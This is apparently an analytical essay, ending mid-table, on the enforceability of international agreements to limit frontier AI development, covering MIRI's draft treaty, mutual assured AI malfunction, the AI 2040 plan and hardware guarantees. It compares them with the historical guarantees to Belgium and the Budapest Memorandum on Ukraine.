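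Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft agreement. Each power could have a switch to shut down the other's chips permanently, or chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep working. The powers could also put their data centres in third countries, as in *AI 2040*.

### Sabotage without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose relying on the threat of sabotage alone. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country raced to build superintelligence, its rivals would fear for their survival and sabotage the project. They would begin with spying and covert tampering, then launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and bomb the data centre if nothing else worked. Expecting this,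 no country would find the attempt worthwhile. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already roughly in this position.

MAIM does not depend on anyone keeping a promise, since a frightened rival would attack to protect itself. Under nuclear deterrence, a country can retaliate after it is attacked, but under MAIM it has to sabotage its rival's project before the superintelligence is finished.

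Critics object that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Companies improve AI a little at a time, and a training run for a new commercial model looks much like one for a weapon. Governments could draw the line at handing AI research over to AI. This is clearer than "superintelligence", but companies can cross it gradually too, with machines doing a tenth of the research one year and half of it the next. Defenders can fairly reply that nuclear deterrence has worked without exact red lines. An uncertain line may make a cautious government stop early, but it may also lead a bold one to test the limit.

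Escalation is a more serious worry, because a cyberattack that cuts the power to a data centre may also cut it to a nearby hospital or radar station, and the victim might think a war had started. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, and build data centres far from cities. Both would help. But covert methods, which are the least likely to start a war, are also poor at deterring, because engineers whose training run keeps failing may blame their own code, and their government has no reason to stop if it does not know it is under attack.

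The last objection is that a country could hide its chips, spread them over many sites or put them underground. It could also keep copies of its model elsewhere, so that an attack would delay it by only a few weeks. The usual reply is that frontier projects are still too large to hide, and that spies can watch the people as well as the buildings. That reply is reasonable for now, but it depends on the same conditions as a treaty, and without inspectors rivals have fewer ways to check those conditions. Barnett and Scher saw this weakness in their "Threat of Sabotage" world.

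In practice, MAIM and Article XII both rely on the threat of attack. Under a treaty, though, a government could at least consult inspection reports before deciding whether to attack, and a rival that was complying could prove it.

### How the agreement could fail

Scher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their plan, especially the threats from a country that stays outside the agreement and from a secret government project in a country that has joined. If only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without global enforcement, it might take a couple of years for the next country to catch up.

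Fear of cheating could also break the agreement, even if nobody was cheating. MIRI's researchers expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the ban and building superintelligence themselves. This is the trust dilemma again. It makes false alarms dangerous, because a government that wrongly believed China had a hidden data centre would have the same reason to race as one that was right.

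Keeping existing chips adds to the danger. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to break out, giving the others plenty of time to respond. Scher and colleagues decided against this because people would lose the benefits of AI they already use, and the agreement would become harder to accept. They also assume that progress still needs a lot of computing power for training, though they already saw signs of this changing in models that improve by "thinking" for longer during use, which requires inference compute rather than training compute.

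The most immediate obstacle is that neither government wants such a deal. Scher and colleagues suggest working up to it, starting with a promise by the two powers not to launch AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. They would then set up secure channels and notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits and test inspections. The incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 roughly fits the second stage, but the published accounts of the summit contain no pledge on such cyberattacks or on reporting training runs.

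Waiting for a better political moment is risky, according to Barnett. *The Closing Window* rates weak enforcement and the refusal of inspections as reversible, but finds that they can cause failures that are far harder to undo. Either can make research restrictions collapse, and a refusal can also lead directly to the training of a catastrophically dangerous model. Adding inspectors and penalties later is therefore a weaker option than it first seems, because the damage may be permanent by then.

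Public dependence on AI makes this worse. If nobody trusts the monitoring, Barnett's fallback is to switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm that they are off. A government could do that fairly easily while AI is a convenience, but a shutdown would do much more harm once hospitals, banks and tax offices cannot work without AI. Barnett rates such dependence as difficult to reverse.

He admits that nobody may be able to tell when the point of no return has come, and takes this as a reason to act early. On its own, that argument would justify a halt at almost any date, even long before any real danger. It is more persuasive as a case for modest measures that keep a later ban possible. Governments could start tracking chips, pay for research into inspection methods and avoid building secret data centres without first agreeing that superintelligence would be a catastrophe.

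## A slowdown designed to make breach unprofitable: AI 2040

*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would let AI keep improving, but slowly and in public view, whereas MIRI's draft would stop frontier AI and threaten anyone who restarted it. The terms of *AI 2040* should leave neither the United States nor China much to gain from cheating. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. They present the plan as a story about what governments should do, not as a prediction.

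The deal in the story delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by preventing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds a better one faster.

### The terms of the deal

As in MIRI's draft, inspectors would make sure that new chips went only to licensed data centres, and the two governments would track down existing chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan but is not one of its named authors, reports the authors' estimate that this search would find 98.5% of them. The chips found would also move into licensed data centres, which the other side's auditors could enter.

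In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview, Kokotajlo says he thinks monitoring is manageable because big companies' large data centres would hold about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would then add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

AI companies would publish how they train their models but keep the weights and their customers' conversations private. Each government would regulate its own companies, without a global regulator, and the two governments would raise the permitted level of AI together. In the mid-2030s they would pause AI development when systems roughly matched the best human experts, and use huge numbers of those systems to work on making more capable ones safe. If that work failed, the pause would continue.

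Companies in other countries could copy the published methods and catch up. AI 2040 supports this as a way to reduce the risk that a single company or government gains overwhelming power, or that a country expecting to be left behind starts a war.

### Why a cheat should expect to lose

A government could cheat in a data centre that its rival already watches, but research there is public, so outsiders should notice a forbidden project quickly. Kokotajlo prefers this openness to monthly audits, because a company could do as it liked between them.

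It could also hide some chips. The authors worked through a case in which the Chinese Communist Party installs smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the authors, gives a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. Alexander writes that even with all of the missing 1.5%, a cheat would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

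Some people think a small team could reach superintelligence much faster. Kokotajlo replies that if a hidden project could do it in two years, the far larger open projects could do it in a few months. The other parties could discover the hidden project late, abandon the deal and still reach superintelligence first.

According to Forethought, AI 2040 estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, and it gives the United States 35% of the world's compute in 2040. That is 70 times what a hidden project with 0.5% would have, so the United States would be about 20 times as fast and could do in five weeks what would take the hidden project two years. By this rough calculation, even if the United States needed three months to switch its data centres over, it could notice the cheating as late as the twentieth month and still catch up.

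The rivals also need to be closely matched. A country with much better methods or far more chips would restart the race in front, however quickly the others detected the breach. Open research removes most of the advantage in methods, and letting other countries build chips reduces the advantage in chips. Whoever breaks the deal should then get a short lead followed by a fairly even race, which both sides signed the deal to avoid.

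The *Five counterintuitive insights* post is less reassuring than this argument. It gives about a 20% risk that a covert project overtakes the other parties to the deal, or comes close enough to force them to abandon it.

### If the deal collapses

The same author cites an estimate of about a 50% chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years, or about 7% a year. At that rate, in the earlier repeated game with one round a year, d would be at most about 0.93, even for a perfectly patient government.

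If the deal collapsed, the race that followed would be faster than the one it had prevented, because both sides would have kept building data centres. Forethought reads the plan as implying that total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Kokotajlo gives a milder example, in which a year shrinks to perhaps a month by 2033. Companies would also have published methods that the deal forbids them to use, and a defector could start using these at once.

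The large data centres that would let honest countries overtake a hidden project would also let a country that openly broke the deal finish its own project before anyone could react. The plan therefore puts new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the other country could shut them down or destroy them. If China moved to seize the American site in Mongolia, the Americans would wreck their own chips as they left. Both countries would then fall back on agreed stocks of chips in "cold storage", which would roughly restore the balance that existed before the deal.

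Forethought doubts that anyone would punish a defector by destroying its data centres. The fear of retaliation that prevents a nuclear first strike could here prevent the punishment, because if China destroyed American data centres, it would expect to lose its own. China would also be worse placed in the race that followed. In the plan's 2040, it has 20% of the world's compute to America's 35%, but only 8% of the compute in cold storage to America's 80%. To stop the defector rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy.

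Nobody would be bound to carry out the destruction, so the deal is still an unenforced guarantee. The threat also works better against China than against the United States. An American government that broke the deal and provoked the destruction would suffer enormous economic damage, but it would again have ten times China's compute. China would, however, keep everything it had learned from the published research.

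Kokotajlo expects the deal to grow stronger over time, because each year both economies would have more to lose if it failed. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even with the plan in place, but still considers the plan better than the alternatives.

### Chips that restrict their own use

The gain from cheating also depends on what the chips can be used for. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a proposed device called a flexHEG. It places a second processor beside an AI chip, inside a casing that disables the device if someone tampers with it. This processor can report what the chip has done or stop it from doing forbidden work. "Guarantee" here means a technical property of the chip rather than a diplomatic promise.

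They model two powers that already have an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each. If one defects, the other finds out and a race begins. Winning that race is worth V, while losing it is worth 0. There is also a chance q that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, worth 0 as well. Let w be the chance that the first to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Neither side gains by defecting as long as:

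V(1 − q)w < 1

Aarne and Petrie set V, the value of winning, at 1.5 and q at 10%. The agreement is then stable if w is below 0.74, so a government would need odds of about three to one before cheating looked worthwhile. If V were 2, the limit would fall to about 0.56.

AI 2040 also says that the agreement is stable whatever w is, once q is above 1/V. This looks like a slip, since its own inequality gives 1 − 1/V. With V at 1.5, a one in three chance of catastrophe is enough to make the agreement stable, rather than two in three. The paper is too optimistic in another respect, as it acknowledges, because a government would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a nuclear war or an AI takeover. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on w drops from 0.74 to about 0.68.

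The inequality covers the temptation to cheat a partner who complies. It leaves out the fear that the partner will cheat first, which matters in a trust dilemma. Suppose that if both sides start racing at the same moment, each has an even chance of winning. With V at 1.5 and q at 10%, a government's position is as follows:

| First defector's chance of winning (w) | Value of defecting first | Value of being second | Confidence in the other side needed to comply |
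|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.68 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 42% |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 0.27 | No amount is enough |

An agreement with w at 0.7 is stable by the original test but would be fragile in practice, because one bad intelligence report could push a government's confidence below 83%. The best agreement is therefore the one that gives the first defector the smallest advantage, and Aarne and Petrie compare two designs on this basis.

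In the first, the chips only report. A government can still break the rules, but the others see it quickly and can respond with their own unrestricted chips, so w stays close to 0.5. However, everyone can start racing at once, so a breakdown would be sudden and dangerous. That danger could make the agreement more stable, since a higher q gives both sides more reason to keep it.

In the second, the chips block forbidden work. This prevents most cheating, but a government that found a way round the controls would have a big advantage over rivals whose chips were still restricted. If it had to unlock each chip by hand, its advantage would grow slowly, but a software flaw might let it unlock huge numbers at once, and w could then be well above 0.74.

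The second design has another weakness if the chips need regular approval from other governments to keep running. A government that had secretly freed its own chips from this requirement could shut down its rivals' data centres by withholding approval. The "continue" messages in *AI 2040* carry the same risk. They lower w if the honest side can withhold them from the cheat, but raise it sharply if the cheat has already disabled its own switch. For two powers that distrust each other, chips that only report seem safer.

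### How ready the hardware is

FlexHEGs were still a proposal in 2025. Aarne and Petrie expected early versions to be improvised and not fully trustworthy to rival states. Designers could borrow from existing security chips, but most of those are made for commercial customers, who face weaker attackers than a hostile government. The tamper-proof casing is the hardest part to check, so rivals might have to design it together from scratch, or each build a casing and put one inside the other. Inspectors would also take apart finished devices at random. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

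Simpler monitoring may come sooner. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, though they would need to build and install new equipment. Alexander thinks the devices that *AI 2040* needs would take one or two years. But Friedman reports that its authors rate core work on physical inspection, reliable reporting and large-scale monitoring as "not started or not on track". He objects that the plan goes from immature prototypes to worldwide monitoring in about three years.

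### Whether both sides would sign

Aarne and Petrie also apply their model to the decision to join an agreement. Suppose the leading country sees an 80% chance of winning an open race. With the same V and q, racing is worth 1.08 to it, so it does not join. It would join if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at more than about 17%, or if the other side offered it enough in return.

The largest concession in *AI 2040* comes from the United States, whose companies would have to publish the methods that put them ahead. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession to China and says it is partly why China might accept. In exchange, the United States would lock in some of its advantage in compute, and he is open to other trades. He also assumes that Chinese intelligence has already penetrated the American AI companies, which would make their secrets worth less than they seem. Still, America's lead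 in compute would shrink from 10:1 to less than 2:1. Kokotajlo thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead.

Friedman argues that the plan wrongly assumes a shared danger is enough to produce a workable bargain. Washington would reject terms generous enough for Beijing, and Beijing would see terms that kept a decisive American lead as containment. Inspectors can detect violations, but they cannot give a country a reason to keep accepting the rules as its power and leaders change. He also doubts that teaching China's leaders about the risks would be enough, because they might understand them fully and still prefer weaker AI under their own control.

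*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China would feel any need for a deal. It estimates the American lead in models at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity and industrial robots. One of the plan's authors replied that if China caught up, the United States would become keener on a deal, because the side that is falling behind has more reason to want one. That is probably true, but it would only make the other side the reluctant one, so the deal needs a period in which both governments think they could lose.

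Another objection in the critique is that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company works out in 2031 how AI could keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi gives way. The author replied that even this would be better than the present situation, and invited better suggestions. But the omission weakens the deterrent, because if the two governments haven't settled what counts as a breach, one might destroy the other's data centres over what the other considers a policy disagreement.

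Friedman reports that individual authors put the chance that governments adopt the plan at between 3% and 15%, while the summary of Kokotajlo's interview gives 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should start by regulating its own companies, perhaps by requiring them to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He guesses this would slow AI progress by a quarter to a half. It should also slow China, since Chinese companies copy so much from American ones, and it would not depend on any Chinese promise.

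### What open research gives to cheats

Publishing research helps hidden projects as well as honest ones. The *Five counterintuitive insights* post estimates the trade-off under three policies:

| Policy | Share of AI progress that hidden projects could use | Share of safety-relevant information available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Publish training code and methods | 38% | 90% |
| Publish only what vetted auditors approve | 24% | 40% |
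| Keep almost everything secret | 7% | 0% |

These are one author's guesses. The post accepts the extra leakage because regulators and outside scientists could judge which AI systems are safe, and because a project with very little compute could do less with what it learned.

In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader objected that researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted governments to restrict what researchers may share. A defender of the plan replied that this could help, but would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that secrecy would not solve the problem between governments, because if Washington and Beijing both had such a method, each could use it without the other knowing.

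The main protection in AI 2040 is to make progress depend on more chips rather than better methods, since governments can guard chips and nobody can copy them over a network. Extra chips would also let companies use designs that are safer but less efficient. Forethought leans towards the opposite policy of stopping chip production and letting methods improve slowly. More of the progress would then leak to hidden projects, but there would be much less compute to race with if the agreement collapsed, and governments could add chips later far more easily than they could remove them.

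AI 2040's own estimates give some support to Forethought. It rates the deal's collapse as more likely than a successful covert project, so building more chips makes the larger danger worse in order to reduce the smaller one. This makes sense only if the two governments would actually destroy the chips when the deal failed.

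## Guarantees to weaker states: Belgium and Ukraine

*AI 2040* depends on governments carrying out a threat that would also harm their own countries, when nobody can force them to do it. Great powers have faced that choice before, when a rival attacked a weaker state whose safety they had promised to defend or at least to respect. Belgium had a guarantee in the strict sense from five powers, whereas Ukraine had only assurances.

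### Who guaranteed Belgium

Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830. It lay on an easy invasion route between France and Germany, and its coast faced England, so each great power wanted to stop the others from controlling it. They agreed to neutralise it. Article 7 of the *Treaty of London, 1839* made Belgium "an Independent and perpetually Neutral State" and required it to stay neutral towards all other states.

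Article 7 places a duty only on Belgium, although popular accounts treat it as the clause that bound Britain to defend Belgium. The guarantee is in a different clause, in which Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia took the whole settlement under their protection. They did not specify what a guarantor had to do, including how many troops it had to send, by when, or whether it had to act if the others refused. The two countries most likely to invade, France and Prussia, were guarantors themselves.

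### Britain's two treaties of 1870

When France and Prussia went to war in July 1870, the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck gave *The Times* a draft treaty showing that France had earlier sought his help in annexing Belgium. William Gladstone's British government decided not to rely on the 1839 promise and offered both sides the same new treaty. Prussia signed on 9 August and France two days later.

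The London Gazette's *Treaty between Her Majesty and the Emperor of the French* committed Britain to use its "naval and military forces" alongside France to defend Belgium's neutrality if the Prussian side violated it. Britain would take no part in the general war. It made Prussia the same promise in case France violated Belgium's neutrality. Both treaties would lapse twelve months after the peace, leaving the guarantee of 1839 as before. The London Gazette's *Treaty between Her Majesty and the King of Prussia* describes the new promise as "subsidiary and accessory" to the old one. Parliament also voted £2 million and 20,000 more soldiers.

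Both sides complied. In September the Prussians trapped a French army at Sedan, a few miles from the border, and it surrendered instead of retreating through Belgium. The Belgians disarmed the few thousand French soldiers who did cross.

Britain had made its threat easier to believe by limiting it. Everyone knew which act would bring Britain in and on whose side, and a short war over Belgium alone would be a smaller commitment for Britain than joining the whole conflict. A country that complied also knew that it would not have to fight Britain over Belgium. But the treaties deterred something that neither side had much reason to do. Prussia was already winning through Alsace and Lorraine and hardly needed to violate Belgian neutrality.

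Even Gladstone did not think the older guarantee bound Britain in all circumstances. That August, he told the House of Commons he could not accept that a guarantor had to act regardless of its position at the time.

### A guarantee that nobody had to carry out alone

Three years earlier, Britain had interpreted another guarantee so narrowly that it was almost useless. France had tried to buy Luxembourg from the Dutch king, and Prussia, which garrisoned the fortress there, objected. Under the settlement of May 1867, Prussia withdrew its troops, Luxembourg demolished the fortress, and the powers placed its neutrality under a "collective guarantee".

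The foreign secretary, Lord Stanley, told Parliament a few weeks later that, as Britain understood the guarantee, the powers might have to act together but none had to act alone. He called it a case of "limited liability". Prussia was a guarantor, so if it invaded, the guarantors could not act together unless Prussia agreed to act against itself. MIRI's draft agreement has the same flaw, since an accused member of its two-country council can veto the response.

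Stanley's reason was practical. Luxembourg has no coast, so Britain could hardly have sent an army there by itself. British statesmen contrasted Luxembourg with Belgium, where they thought each guarantor had its own duty.

German troops entered Luxembourg on 2 August 1914 and Belgium on 4 August. When the French ambassador asked about Luxembourg, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, referred him to the doctrine of 1867. Britain went to war over Belgium but not over Luxembourg. The difference in wording between the two guarantees was only part of the reason, because a German army on the Belgian coast would have threatened Britain far more than one in Luxembourg did.

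### What Germany expected in 1914

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of its general staff until 1906, wanted to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia, which would be slower to mobilise. France had fortified the shared border, so the quick way round was through Belgium.

Schlieffen's route also crossed a corner of the Netherlands. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke, dropped that part because he wanted neutral Dutch ports to supply Germany during the war. A group of powers had guaranteed Belgian but not Dutch neutrality, yet Germany invaded Belgium and spared the Netherlands. This suggests that military convenience mattered much more than the treaty.

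Moltke expected Britain to fight but thought its army, about six divisions at the start, was too small to save France in a short campaign. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, still hoped to keep Britain out. On 29 July he offered to take no French territory in Europe if Britain stayed neutral, and to respect Belgium's integrity after the war if Belgium had not sided against Germany. Britain refused the next day.

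A guarantee deters an invader if p × L is greater than G, where G is the invader's gain from invading, L is what it expects to lose if the guarantor fights, and p is the chance that the guarantor fights. In 1870 G was small. In 1914 G was very large because German planners saw Belgium as the way to win the war, and they thought L was small because they expected France to fall before Britain could do much. If they valued the route at 10 and expected to lose 2 if Britain fought, even certain British intervention would not have deterred them. The British blockade and the mass armies of the following years showed that they had underestimated their losses, but deterrence depended on what they expected when they decided to invade.

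Some historians blame Grey for leaving it unclear how likely Britain was to defend Belgium. On 31 July he asked both France and Germany to promise to respect Belgian neutrality. France agreed, and Germany avoided answering. The next day the German ambassador asked whether Britain would stay neutral if Germany kept out of Belgium, and Grey would not commit himself. Unlike in 1870, Germany could not be sure of gaining anything by complying. An earlier and clearer warning might have made Bethmann more cautious in July, when he could still have restrained Austria. By August it was probably too late. In 1913 the general staff had dropped its alternative plan, which was to attack Russia first, so keeping out of Belgium would have meant abandoning the only plan it had.

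On 4 August Bethmann told the German parliament that the invasion broke international law and promised to make amends once Germany had achieved its military aims. That evening he complained to the British ambassador that Britain was going to war "just for a scrap of paper".

### How the guarantee brought Britain in

The treaty guaranteeing Belgium's neutrality mattered a good deal in London. In late July 1914 the British cabinet concluded that any action over Belgium would be more a matter of policy than of legal obligation, and many ministers opposed going to war for France. But on 2 August the cabinet agreed that a substantial violation of Belgian neutrality would compel Britain to act. Two ministers resigned, but the government survived and entered the war fairly united.

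Britain had other reasons to fight, including its fear of a Europe under German control and its naval arrangements with France. It might have joined the war later without the guarantee to Belgium. But the guarantee helped ministers who disagreed about France to agree on when and why to fight, and it was easy to explain to the public.

Belgium's decision to resist also mattered, because Britain would have had a much weaker case for intervening if Belgium had accepted Germany's demand for free passage and its offer to pay for any damage. Belgium fought, spent most of the next four years under occupation, and recovered its independence when Germany lost. So the guarantee had some value to Belgium even though it failed to deter Germany. After the war Belgium gave up its permanent neutrality, and Britain used the formula of 1870 again at Locarno in 1925, promising to act against whichever side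 broke the peace on Germany's western border.

### What Ukraine gave up

*The Budapest Memorandum* (Cruise, 2026) reports that about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 heavy bombers were in Ukraine when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Only the United States and Russia had more. Ukraine had declared in 1990 that it meant to become a non-nuclear state, but many in its parliament wanted something in return.

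The Clinton administration reviewed its policy in the spring of 1993 and offered to help Ukraine and Russia reach a settlement, as Euromaidan Press (2014) recounts. The three countries' presidents agreed the practical terms in Moscow in January 1994. Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia for dismantling, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in return, and the United States would help pay. Ukraine ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that November, and on 5 December the leaders of Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the security document in Budapest. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

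The *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994) has six short paragraphs. In the first three, Russia, Britain and the United States promise to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to threaten or use force against it, and not to coerce it economically. In the fifth, they promise not to use nuclear weapons against it unless it attacks them or their allies alongside a nuclear state. Most of these promises repeated commitments the three states already had, for instance under the UN Charter.

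The other two paragraphs contain the only remedies. Paragraph 4 commits the three to seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine suffered or was threatened with an attack "in which nuclear weapons are used". Paragraph 6 commits all four to consult if questions arose about the commitments. The text therefore required only consultation in response to a non-nuclear invasion. The three also have vetoes in the Security Council, so Russia could block any Council response to its own attack. France and China made shorter pledges of their own.

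### Assurances and guarantees

The English text has "assurances" in its title, while the Russian and Ukrainian texts use their words for "guarantees". All three are equally valid.

Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who worked on the text, explains the choice of the word "assurances" to Averre (2026), in *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin*. Early in 1994 his superiors told him to have the Russian and Ukrainian delegations state on the record that they understood the word in its English sense. "We wanted nothing to suggest that there would be a military commitment," he says. The Ukrainians asked what Washington would do if Russia broke its word. The Americans replied that they would do something, but would not send the 82nd Airborne, a division of paratroopers. They never discussed the response in detail.

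Ukraine therefore knew that the memorandum did not make anyone its ally. Lawyers still disagree about whether it is a legal instrument or only a political one, a question Thomas Grant examines in the *Polish Yearbook of International Law*. It took effect as soon as the four leaders signed it, and the US Senate never voted on it. Belarus and Kazakhstan, which also had Soviet weapons on their territory, received nearly identical documents on the same day. In 2013, when Belarus complained that American sanctions broke its version, the US embassy in Minsk replied that the document was not legally binding. Russia could have seen from that reply how seriously Washington took these documents, a year before it seized Crimea.

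### The breaches of 2014 and 2022

Russian troops without insignia took over Crimea in late February 2014, and Russia annexed it in March. These actions broke the first two paragraphs of the Budapest Memorandum. Ukraine called for consultations, and its foreign minister met his American and British counterparts in Paris, but the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, declined to attend. Vladimir Putin suggested that the revolution in Kyiv had created a new state, to which Russia had promised nothing. Lavrov later claimed that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, though the memorandum's first three paragraphs contain other promises.

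Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea. The United States and the European Union imposed sanctions, but Washington did not agree to supply anti-tank missiles until the end of 2017. In October 2014 Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations as a treaty, which helped its legal case but had no effect on the fighting in the east.

In February 2022, days before the full-scale invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine had asked for consultations three times since 2014 without success and would now ask a fourth time. Putin justified the attack as self-defence, which the memorandum allows, and Russia vetoed another resolution. This time the United States and Britain responded on a much larger scale, freezing Russian reserves, tightening sanctions and sending weapons. American military aid alone came to about $66 billion by January 2025.

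The memorandum did not require any of that aid and probably did little to cause it. Ukraine's resistance seems to have mattered more. Ukrainian forces hardly fought in Crimea in 2014, but in 2022 they held Kyiv and gave outsiders something to support. Belgium's resistance had the same effect in 1914. Voluntary aid can also stop. In October 2026, American intelligence on Russian missile launches stopped reaching Ukraine for a time, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Trump's Ukraine negotiators face bipartisan pushback during closed-door Senate briefing* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio blamed a software fault. Earlier that month, the newspaper's sources had said Washington was threatening to cut off intelligence and weapons if Ukraine kept attacking Russian oil refineries.

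### How much the memorandum proves

Many people take Ukraine's case as proof that written promises are worthless. Russia broke its promise to Ukraine after repeating it in a joint statement with the United States as late as December 2009. Germany had similarly broken its promise to Belgium after its foreign minister assured a parliamentary committee in 1913 that Germany would respect the treaties. A state can repeat a promise whether or not it intends to keep it, so Aumann's objection applies, and these statements should not have reassured anyone very much.

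But Russia kept its promise about borders for nearly twenty years after signing it, and it has not invaded Kazakhstan, which received the same text. The promise may not have caused that restraint, because Russia was weak in the 1990s and its government had little wish to fight Ukraine. The comparison shows that Russia's aims and opportunities explain its behaviour better than the wording of its promise.

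Defenders of the Western signatories point out that these states never promised to fight, so they did not break their word by staying out. This is correct for the memorandum as written, which makes Budapest a poor test of guarantees in the strict sense. It tests only whether a state will keep its own promise when the sole formal remedy is a meeting. The defence is less convincing as an account of the bargain, because Ukraine had asked for more and the Americans said they would do something, without settling what.

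The memorandum may also have been better for Ukraine than keeping the weapons, which would not have given it a reliable deterrent straight away because Moscow held the launch codes. Pifer says that most of the facilities for maintaining the weapons were in Russia and would have been very expensive to replace. He doubts that NATO, the European Union or most countries would have wanted close relations with a Ukraine that kept the weapons. Ash Carter, a former US defence secretary, told a conference for the memorandum's 25th anniversary that Ukraine had made "the right choice", according to Harvard's Belfer Center.

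Ukraine lacked the launch codes, but it had physical possession of the warheads, along with engineers and factories that had built Soviet missiles, and might have gained full control in time. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that it should keep a nuclear deterrent because no Western promise would protect it. But Russia would have had a strong reason to attack before Ukraine gained control, and few countries would have helped Ukraine. Ukraine therefore gave up a chance of a deterrent that carried considerable risk. That chance had some value, though less than a working arsenal, and Ukraine could perhaps have traded it for a better promise.

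### A lasting concession for a promise Russia could break

The bargain was weak because Ukraine could not realistically get its warheads back once it had sent them to Russia, while Russia could stop honouring its promise to respect the border at any time.

In the repeated game described earlier, a state that cheats gets 5 points once and then drops to 1 a round, because the other side stops complying. A state that has disarmed for good cannot do that. If it has no other way to hit back, the cheat goes on collecting 5, which beats the 3 for compliance however patient the cheat is. Outsiders then have to supply the whole penalty. If they cost the cheat s points in every later round, the promise holds only when:

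d × s ≥ 2

With d at 0.9, the penalty s must be at least about 2.2. If the cheat sees only a 50% chance that outsiders will act, s must be at least about 4.4, which is nearly enough to cancel its entire gain. The Budapest Memorandum did not commit anyone to impose a penalty. Ukraine still had its conventional army, which was weak in 2014 but much stronger by 2022, and most of the harm to Russia has come from that army and the weapons sent to it.

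The exchange of warheads for reactor fuel in the 1994 settlement worked. Under the Moscow terms, Ukraine would ship at least 200 warheads within ten months while Russia delivered the fuel over the same period, so either side could stop if the other failed to deliver. Brundage's scheme for building up a joint AI laboratory works in the same way. Negotiators could not divide the security promise into instalments like this, because Ukraine would need protection for as long as it had a stronger neighbour.

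The promise also had to hold after the leaders who made it left office. Leonid Kuchma, who signed for Ukraine, told Averre that he had no doubts about Boris Yeltsin's friendly attitude and could not have foreseen how Russia would change under Putin. Pifer likewise says that nobody planned for a violation in detail because they were dealing with Yeltsin. Their trust in Yeltsin was reasonable, but Ukraine's concession was permanent. If a hostile government has a 5% chance of taking power each year, the chance of avoiding one for twenty years is about 36%.

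A broken assurance makes states less willing to accept the next disarmament agreement, including states that had no part in the first one. Khaleej Times' *Ukraine cannot risk another Budapest Memorandum as Trump delays guarantees* (2026) reports that hardliners in Tehran are pushing a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and argues that a Ukrainian peace without guarantees would strengthen their case.

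### The talks of 2025 and 2026

Ukraine's negotiators say they want to avoid another Budapest Memorandum. Zelensky told reporters in October 2026 that they were discussing "not the Budapest Memorandum, not a piece of paper", but detailed American guarantees backed by a vote of Congress, according to LB.ua's *Зеленський про гарантії безпеки від США* (2026). He also said that every guarantee would have to depend on a strong Ukrainian army with secure funding. He defines a guarantee as a written promise that "If Putin attacks Ukraine, Trump will attack Putin", according to UA.News' *Zelenskyy explained what security guarantees the U.S. should provide to Ukraine*.

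In December 2025 the American envoys Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff first offered guarantees modelled on Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which allies treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but each still decides what help to give. In January 2026 the Coalition of the Willing, a group of mostly European states that support Ukraine, set out its own plan in the *Paris Declaration* (2026).

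| | Budapest Memorandum, 1994 | Paris Declaration, January 2026 | American offer, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | None | US-led mission, with a commission to decide who broke the ceasefire and what should follow | Promised, without details |
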